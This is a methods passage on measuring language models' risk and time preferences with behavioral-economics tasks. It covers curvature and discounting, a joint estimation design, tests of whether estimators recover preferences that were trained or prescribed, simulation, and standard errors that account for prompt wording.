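The weights in the time row imply that money in a month counts 98.4% as much as money today for GPT-3.5 and 94.9% as much for people. If those monthly factors held all year, ρ would be about 21% for GPT-3.5 and 87% for people. The sooner payment was always today, so the factors combine β and δ, which the data can't separate. GPT-3.5's allocations in the budget task followed the exchange rate almost perfectly, whereas in Goli and Singh the interest rate barely affected its choices between dates.

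Chen and colleagues estimated each domain separately, so risk and time did not share a parameter. For GPT-3.5 the two domains could almost have shared r, since the separate estimates are 0.51 and 0.53. But r is also 0.51 for choices between meat and tomatoes, and the weights in all four domains are close to one half. It would be odd for the same preferences to govern risk, delay, generosity and food, so the similar values of r may not reflect a preference common to risk and time.

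A simple rule, dividing points in proportion to the exchange rates, explains the numbers better. If a point buys 3 units of one good or 1 unit of the other, a model following this rule spends 75 points on the first and 25 on the second, and ends up with 225 units and 25 units. The ratio of the amounts is 9, the square of the ratio of the exchange rates. A chooser with equal weights and r = 0.5 would make the same choices as the rule at any exchange rates. The rule therefore yields a weight of 0.5, an r of 0.5 and a perfect consistency score in every set of tasks, whatever the goods are. All of GPT-3.5's estimates are within 0.04 of these values.

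The model's choices under new wording also suggest that it follows a rule based on the displayed numbers. When the prompt gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, the budgets stayed the same, but the average consistency score fell to 0.901 for risk, 0.884 for time and 0.698 for sharing with another person. For risk and time, the correlation between relative prices and relative amounts went from nearly −1 to about −0.1. Dividing the points in proportion to the new numbers would weaken the correlation in this way. If the goods cost 1 point and 3 points per unit, spending 25 points on the first and 75 on the second buys 25 units of each, and the same rule buys equal amounts at any other prices. Following this rule alone would still be consistent behavior, so the model must have made other errors.

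Consistency also fell, to 0.843 for risk and 0.908 for time, when the model had to choose from 11 listed divisions. Chen and colleagues suspect it tended to pick the first or last option. The changes in wording and format also lowered people's consistency, but by less. Raising the temperature or assigning the model an age, gender or education did not significantly change its consistency. Chen and colleagues did not estimate preferences from the two less consistent conditions, so we don't know whether r would have stayed near 0.5.

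Later work has not settled this. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the budget tasks with four models, but only for risk and for sharing with another person. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that results from such tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choice. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using consistency scores to evaluate models without labeled answers. It warns that the efficiency index can equal 1 even when the axiom fails, and that small changes in the chosen amounts can make the index jump.

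No published study appears to have fitted a language model's lottery choices and dated choices in one likelihood. The time row in the table combines curvature with discounting, but it has no separate δ and no link to the lotteries. The life-cycle study of financial advice mentioned earlier estimated risk aversion and a discount factor together, but from recommendations about saving and spending.

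### One utility function or two?

The human columns in the table show the main problem with using the same r for risk and time. Among people, r was 0.665 for risk and 0.019 for time, so adjusting their discount rate with the risk estimate would badly overcorrect it.

Andreoni and Sprenger tested the shared curve directly in their companion paper, *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*. Eighty students divided money between two dates under several levels of risk. In one condition, both payments were certain. In another, each payment had a 50% chance of arriving, decided by its own random draw. As in the florin experiment, halving both chances should leave the best choice unchanged if utility is additive over time.

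The students put all the money on one date in 80.7% of their answers when payment was certain, but in only 26.1% when it was risky. As the interest rate rose, they moved money to the later date much faster under certainty. The fitted discount rate was about 30% a year in both conditions, but utility was close to linear under certainty and substantially curved under risk. Probability weighting can't explain this difference, because it would distort two equal chances of payment equally.

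But the standard model worked well when every payment was risky. Parameters fitted to the condition where each payment had a 50% chance explained 88% of the variation in average divisions when the later payment's chance was 40%, and 58% when the sooner payment's chance was 40%. Andreoni and Sprenger concluded that people have a special preference for certainty.

Stephen Cheung (2015) offered another explanation in a comment. With separate draws, someone who puts everything on one date has a 50% chance of getting nothing, while someone who divides the money has only a 25% chance. Dividing is therefore a form of diversification and may have little to do with the utility curve for each payment. The effect was half as large when Cheung used a single draw for both payments, which removes this advantage, and it disappeared when he used price lists instead of budgets.

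Miao and Zhong (2015) ran a richer version and found support for separating risk attitudes from the willingness to move money between dates, rather than for a preference for certainty. In their reply, Andreoni and Sprenger maintained that measures of risk preference can't stand in for the desire for smooth payments, and said the new studies reinforced this point.

*Discounting Behavior* (2014), by Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, who developed the paired price lists, argues that researchers have to account for curvature somehow because a discount rate applies to utility, not to money. In separate work on intertemporal risk, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues gave up the original model's assumption that utility simply adds up over time. They found that people are correlation averse, meaning that they dislike gambles in which a good outcome on one date comes with a good outcome on the other,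 and a bad one with a bad one. Someone with additive utility would not care how the outcomes were paired.

Correlation aversion would also explain why Cheung's change mattered, because diversifying across dates only helps a chooser who cares how the payments combine. Together, these experiments make a single additive utility function hard to defend for people. They don't show how much the two curves differ, because the size of the difference depends on whether the task lets people spread their risk.

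Whether a language model values risky and delayed money with the same utility curve is an open question. It might use one curve because it does the same calculation for both, or different curves because advice about investing comes from different kinds of text than advice about saving.

### When a choice might not count

Certainty may affect β as well as r. In *Temptation*, the economist J. Lucas Reddinger studies work instead of money. Participants divided 360 rows of a dull counting task between two consecutive Wednesdays. They chose on the Monday before the first Wednesday, and again on that Wednesday, when the work was about to start. Someone with present bias would put off more work the second time.

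Most economics experiments pay for one randomly selected decision, so any single decision probably won't take effect. In the September 2025 version of the paper, Reddinger estimated a β of 0.895 when each choice had a 10% chance of counting, as in that method, and 0.281 when the choice was certain to count. The estimates in the August 2024 version were 1.009 and 0.581, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

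This result is hard to reconcile with Andreoni and Sprenger's companion experiment. Each student made 84 decisions, one of which counted, so even the "certain" payments had only a 1-in-84 chance of counting. A special preference for certainty could affect those answers only if the students treated each decision as the only one. Reddinger's participants evidently did not, because the chance that a decision would count changed what they chose.

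The finding complicates comparisons between people and language models. Most human estimates of β come from choices that were unlikely to be carried out, and a language model's choices in an experiment are never carried out. But a researcher could tell the model in half the prompts that the user's bank will carry out its choice, and in the other half that there is a one-in-ten chance of this. If the fitted β differs between the two halves, comparisons with people must also match the stated probability that a choice will be carried out.

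### A joint design for a language model

Cheung's result with price lists is a reason not to measure the two curves with different kinds of task. If a model's r for risk came from binary choices and its r for time came from dividing points, a difference between the two values might reflect only the format. To avoid this, every question, including those about dividing money, can be a choice between options labeled A and B.

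| Prompt set | Example | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Lotteries | $40 in a month, or an even chance of $100 in a month | curvature under risk, r_R |
| Single payments, delayed start | $100 in a month, or $115 a year after that | δ, for a given r_T |
| Single payments, immediate start | $100 today, or $115 in a year | β, for a given r_T |
| Divided payments | $100 in a month, or $50 in a month and $50 a year after that | curvature over time, r_T |

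All the lotteries pay on the same date, and the other sets contain no stated risk. The amounts, probabilities and delays should vary widely within each set. The single payments need at least two different delays to test whether one β and one δ fit them all.

The divided payments serve the same purpose as a convex time budget. Suppose a chooser with a ρ of 10% can have either $100 in a month, or $50 in a month and another sum a year later. The table shows the smallest later sum at which the chooser would accept the divided payment.

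| r_T | Background spending on each date | Smallest later sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | $55.00 |
| 0.1 | none | $47.38 |
| 0.5 | none | $10.38 |
| 0.5 | $100 | $46.03 |
| 0.5 | $1,000 | $53.75 |

With r_T = 0.5 and no background spending, the chooser would give up $50 next month for $10.38 a year later. A language model asked to advise a user would be unlikely to recommend that. If its lottery choices imply an r of 0.5 without background spending, a few divided payments would show that the same curve doesn't apply to dates. But background spending can hide a good deal of curvature, as the last two rows show. The prompts should therefore state what else the user has on each date, and the fit should use the same figure for lotteries and dated payments.

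Every menu should appear with its options in both orders. For an open-weight model, the researcher can fit the formula by least squares to the score gaps that remain after mirroring. For a model that returns only answers, the likelihood needs a separate intercept for the first-listed option in each prompt set.

The likelihood also needs a rule for turning values into choice probabilities. Noise on dollar equivalents avoids the worst effect of combining CRRA with additive noise. Without background spending, and for curvatures below 1, the equivalents are

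V = [Σ p_i·x_i^(1−r_R)]^(1/(1−r_R)) for a lottery that pays x_i with probability p_i,

V = [Σ D_s·x_s^(1−r_T)]^(1/(1−r_T)) for payments of x_s after s years.

The weight D_s is 1 for a payment today and βδ^s for any later one. For a single delayed payment, the second formula reduces to x_s·D_s^(1/(1−r_T)), so single payments can't separate r_T from β and δ. The divided payments supply the missing information. Leaving out the intercepts, the joint log-likelihood is

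ln L = Σ_lotteries ln P(choice; r_R, κ_R) + Σ_dated ln P(choice; r_T, β, δ, κ_T),

where each P is the logistic choice rule applied to the difference in V. Lotteries and dated payments need separate precisions. If they had to share one, a model that was merely less consistent about dates could appear to have a different curve for them.

To test whether r may be shared, the researcher fits the model twice, once with r_R and r_T free and once with r_R = r_T. If the answers are independent and the formula is right, twice the difference in log-likelihood should exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time when the curves are the same. Repeated answers from a language model may not meet either condition. If the formula fits one menu badly, asking about that menu a thousand times repeats the same error, and the test counts each repetition as new evidence. Resampling the menus is safer. The researcher draws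 a new set of menus at random from the old one, with replacement, refits both curves, and repeats this many times to see how much r_R − r_T varies.

With enough menus, even a trivial difference in curvature will be statistically significant, so its effect on the discount rate matters more than its significance. For single payments with a linear rate of 25% and no background spending, a curvature of 0.5 gives a ρ of 11.8%. The correct ρ is 14.3% if the right curvature is 0.4, and 23.6% if it is 0.05. In the second case, sharing r would be a serious mistake, and the discount rate should be calculated using r_T alone.

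A further question tests whether utility is additive across dates, without estimating any parameters. Option A pays either $100 on both of two dates or nothing on either, with equal probability. Option B pays $100 on either the first date only or the second date only, with equal probability. Each date has a 50% chance of $100 under both options, so additive utility makes them equally good for any r, β and δ. If a model still prefers B after mirroring, it is correlation averse, like Andersen and colleagues' subjects, and the formulas above need another parameter for payments that are both risky and delayed.

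Agreement between r_R and r_T would also need a check, because GPT-3.5 had the same r for gambles, delays and groceries and so would have passed the test. A fifth prompt set should therefore replace the two dated payments with quantities of two ordinary goods, keeping the numbers the same. If these choices also yield the same curvature, the model is probably applying one rule to the numbers in the prompt, and the shared r should not be used to correct its discount rate.

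## Checking that an estimate recovers a known preference

Researchers can't check whether a fitted r or δ is correct if they don't know the chooser's actual preferences. This problem is hard to avoid with people, because even when experimenters pay subjects according to a formula, the subjects still bring their own attitudes to money. But a researcher can give a language model a known preference, by further training or by instruction, and then check whether the usual estimation method recovers it.

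### Training a risk preference into a model

Buchanan and Foster ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B, whose default risk parameter b was 0.0091 with their standard prompt. They fine-tuned two copies, which means that they trained the model further and so changed its weights. The target for one copy was b* = 0.0001, which is almost risk neutral, and for the other b* = 0.0045. For each training menu, they computed the log-odds of choosing "A" that the target implies:

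log-odds of A = κ(Δμ − b*ΔR).

As before, Δμ is the difference in expected return and ΔR the difference in average squared return. Training then adjusted the weights to bring the gap between the scores for "A" and "B" closer to this number.

If one portfolio has a 14% return and a 40% standard deviation, and another has a 10% return and a 10% standard deviation, Δμ is 4 and ΔR is 1,596. At κ = 1, the log-odds of choosing the riskier portfolio are 3.84 under the first target (a probability of 98%) and −3.18 under the second (4%). Extra terms in the training objective discouraged position bias, answers other than the two labels, and changes in the odds when a third, worse portfolio appeared.

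Buchanan and Foster then estimated b on menus they had not used in training.

| Target b | Recovered b | Standard error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 | 0.999 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 | 0.994 |

The paper states that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but its own figures put the targets 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors away. The errors hardly matter in practice. In the example above, each amounts to less than a tenth of a percentage point of expected return. The estimator may not have caused them, since training could have stopped slightly short of its target. The estimator recovered choice precision equally well. For three copies trained toward κ values of 1, 2 and 4, it gave estimates of 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991.

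This test is easier than it sounds, because the same formula is used in training and fitted afterwards. If training works, the regression is almost certain to recover the trained preference. The test menus also stayed within the training menus' range of returns and deviations. Buchanan and Foster report no results for the fine-tuned copies with their two alternative wordings, one of which had lowered the original model's b almost to zero. A harder test would train the model with one wording and estimate b with another, or train it on a CRRA utility and fit the quadratic one.

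Recovering the known preference shows that the portfolio task and the estimator can detect a preference of this form when a model has one, but not that the untrained model's 0.0091 reflects a preference. In an earlier training run with a simpler objective, the estimator also recovered b = 0.0001, with an R² of 0.9997, but the copy scored only 0.606 for treating identical portfolios alike and 0.355 for ignoring a worse third option. The estimate of b can therefore be nearly perfect even when choices depend heavily on irrelevant features of the menu. The full objective raised the two scores to 0.994 and 0.948.

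The trained copies also provide a benchmark for judging fit. The formula leaves less than 1% of the variation in their score gaps unexplained, compared with 11% for the original model, so quadratic utility describes the original model's choices much less closely.

### Prescribing an interest rate

Fish and colleagues instructed the model instead of training it. They added a sentence to their patience task saying that the user wanted decisions consistent with a given annual interest rate, continuously compounded, with rates from 1% to 20%. For each rate and delay, they chose the two amounts just below and the two just above the point of indifference. At 5% over one year, indifference is at $105.13, so the model should refuse $104 and $105 and accept $106 and $107.

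| Wrong choices | Models |
|---|---|
| 6% | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| 3% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta |
| 2% | Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-4o |
| 1% | Claude 4.1 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
| at most 0.5% | Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, o4-mini |

These error rates are low for such close decisions. A model that ignored the instruction and always applied its own discount rate would be wrong about half the time, because all four amounts would usually fall on the same side of its cutoff.

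Gemini 3 Pro Preview made almost no mistakes in this check, so trouble with compound interest is unlikely to explain why its default discount rate ranged from 9% to 25% depending on the delay. But a model that can apply any rate on request does not necessarily have a rate of its own.

Fish and colleagues counted correct choices but did not estimate a discount rate from the answers, so they tested the models rather than the estimator. Estimating a rate from the answers given under each prescribed rate would test both. Even error-free answers would only narrow the rate to a range, because the amounts rise in steps. For a prescribed rate of 5%, that range would be 4.88% to 5.83% using the one-year answers and 4.94% to 5.09% using the five-year answers.

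### Describing a preference in words

Verbal instructions provide a less exact test. Abels and colleagues wrote personas for 23 combinations of concern for money, equality and the environment, describing these priorities without numerical weights. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games and at 0.83 in separate one-shot questions.

The estimates distinguished extreme personas well but intermediate ones poorly. In the games, personas meant to place weights of one-third and one-half on money had average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. For personas meant to care only about the environment, the average estimated weight was 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the collective-risk game, but 0.42 in the common-pool game.

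The figure may be low because the models followed the persona less closely in that game, or because the game does not separate the motives well. Taking less from a shared resource protects the environment, but it can also raise the player's own earnings by reducing crowding, so a greedy player and an environmentally concerned one can choose the same action.

### Recovery by simulation

Simulating the choices removes the doubt about whether the language model adopted the preference. The researcher picks parameter values, computes the choice probabilities for every menu in the actual experiment, and draws answers at random from those probabilities. The researcher then fits the structural model to these answers as if they were real. Repeating this several hundred times shows whether the estimates centre on the chosen values and how widely they scatter. The exercise needs a range of parameter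 values, because menus that work well at r = 0.2 may provide little information at r = 0.9.

Suppose a researcher estimates r and δ together, assuming noise on dollar equivalents, one utility curve for risk and time, and no background spending. The true values are r = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 a year. If the menus contain only single payments on different dates, the refit can't recover these values.

| r | δ | ρ | Value today of $100 in a year | Value of an even chance of $100 |
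|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.810 | 23.5% | $81 | $50 |
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 11.1% | $81 | $25 |
| 0.8 | 0.959 | 4.3% | $81 | $3 |

All three rows predict the same answers to every question about dated payments, because those answers depend only on δ^(1/(1−r)). The software may return any of these pairs, depending on where its search starts. The simulation would show estimates of r and δ scattered along a curve, while the implied $81 stays stable.

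The last column shows why lotteries help, but the sure amounts have to be well chosen. Suppose κ is 0.1 per dollar and the simulated chooser answers 40 questions about an even chance of $100, half offering a sure $20 and half a sure $30. The standard error of r is then about 0.05. An error of that size would move the estimated ρ from 11.1% to 9.9% or 12.3%.

If the sure amounts are $60 and $70 instead, the chooser takes them 97% and 99% of the time. In 44% of the simulated data sets, the chooser takes the sure amount all 40 times. Any r above −0.36 can reproduce these answers when κ is high enough, so these data sets don't show whether the chooser is risk-averse.

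The portfolio task can fail in a similar way. If the riskier portfolio always offered an extra return of 0.005 times ΔR, the log-odds would be κ(0.005 − b)ΔR, and only the product κ(0.005 − b) could be estimated from the choices. Buchanan and Foster therefore chose menus in which Δμ and ΔR vary separately. For models that return only answers, they recommend a broad set of menus first, then a second set near the estimated point of indifference. For the same portfolio attributes, one answer at even odds carries as much information as 25 answers at odds of 99 to 1.

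When simulated choices come from the same formula that is being fitted, recovering the parameters shows only that the menus are informative enough. Researchers should also simulate choosers that follow a different rule, such as the proportional rule that seemed to explain GPT-3.5's budget choices. If fitting the formula to those choices also gives a plausible estimate, then a plausible estimate from a real language model is weak evidence of a preference.

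### What a standard error covers

A simulation that redraws only the model's answers leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the researcher's choice of menus and wordings. A thousand answers to one prompt give a precise estimate of the choice probability for that prompt, but little evidence of how the model would answer a paraphrase.

Suppose a model takes the safe option 70% of the time on average, but this share varies between equally reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The table compares three ways of collecting 1,000 answers. The usual standard error treats all the answers as independent.

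| Wordings | Answers per wording | Usual standard error | Standard error including wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points | 15.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1.4 points | 4.9 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1.4 points | 2.5 points |

With a single wording, the usual standard error is about a tenth of the correct one, and researchers can't detect this from the data. They need to add wordings, because collecting more answers per wording barely helps. The same reasoning applies to menus, so researchers should cluster standard errors by menu and wording, treating answers that share either one as related. The menu resampling suggested for the joint design already does this for menus, and researchers can extend it to wordings. Clustering is unreliable with few clusters, so the experiment needs many wordings from the start.

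Buchanan and Foster estimated b for Llama 3.1 8B under three wordings, each time with a standard error of 0.0004 or less. The estimates average 0.0050, but the differences between them imply a standard error of 0.0026 for that average. With only three wordings, the 95% interval runs from −0.006 to 0.016, so even the sign of b is uncertain. The same calculation for Gemma 4 gives an interval from 0.0038 to 0.0054, so its risk aversion is much better established. Both intervals are rough, because the three wordings are not a random sample of possible prompts.

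Scores read directly from an open-weight model contain no sampling error, so any distance between a score gap and the fitted line is an error in the formula. Suppose three menus have utility differences of 2, 4 and 20, and the model's score gaps are 1, 2 and 5. The best-fitting line through zero has a κ of 0.26 and predicts gaps of 0.5, 1.0 and 5.2. The formula underpredicts the two small gaps and overpredicts the large one, which suggests that scores level off as utility differences grow. Repeated runs would give the same residuals, so checking whether the pattern is general requires more menus.

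Buchanan and Foster treat their residuals as a check on the formula. The standard errors for their fine-tuned copies reflect only the scatter of score gaps around the fitted line. The targets may have fallen outside the intervals because these standard errors don't account for training that missed its target.

### Predicting new choices better than a simple rule

A useful estimate should predict choices that were not used to fit it. If some of the 20 answers to a menu go into the fit and the rest into the test, a lookup table of each menu's choice share will predict very well. Abels and colleagues avoided this by keeping all repetitions of a scenario together, in either the fit or the test. For their one-shot questions, they held out each type of task in turn, and in a stricter version they also removed from the fit any menus with the same payoffs as the held-out ones.

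Predicting choices in a different kind of task is a more demanding test. Abels and colleagues fitted their model to choices in one game and used it, without refitting, to predict choices in another. The parameters kept some predictive value.

A model's predictive accuracy is also impressive only if it beats that of a simple alternative. A rule of avoiding the smallest prize might predict Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's lottery choices about as well as Wang, Li and Chen's best utility function, and a rule of picking the higher expected value might match Ge and colleagues' fit for GPT-5.1. Three fixed gambling rates did fit GPT-5 Nano's gambles better than prospect theory, but that comparison used the same choices for fitting and testing.

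For dated payments, the obvious baseline is "always take the sooner payment". GPT-4 chose the later payment in only 16% of its immediate answers to Goli and Singh's questions, so this rule would have correctly predicted the other 84% without using the amounts or the delays.

Accuracy alone can't show whether a fitted discount rate adds anything to such a rule. Average negative log-likelihood is a better measure because it penalises confident mistakes, and lower scores are better. Predicting an 84% chance of the sooner payment on every question scores 0.44 per answer. Predictions from a fitted discount rate must score below 0.44 on new menus to show that the amounts and delays help to explain the choices.
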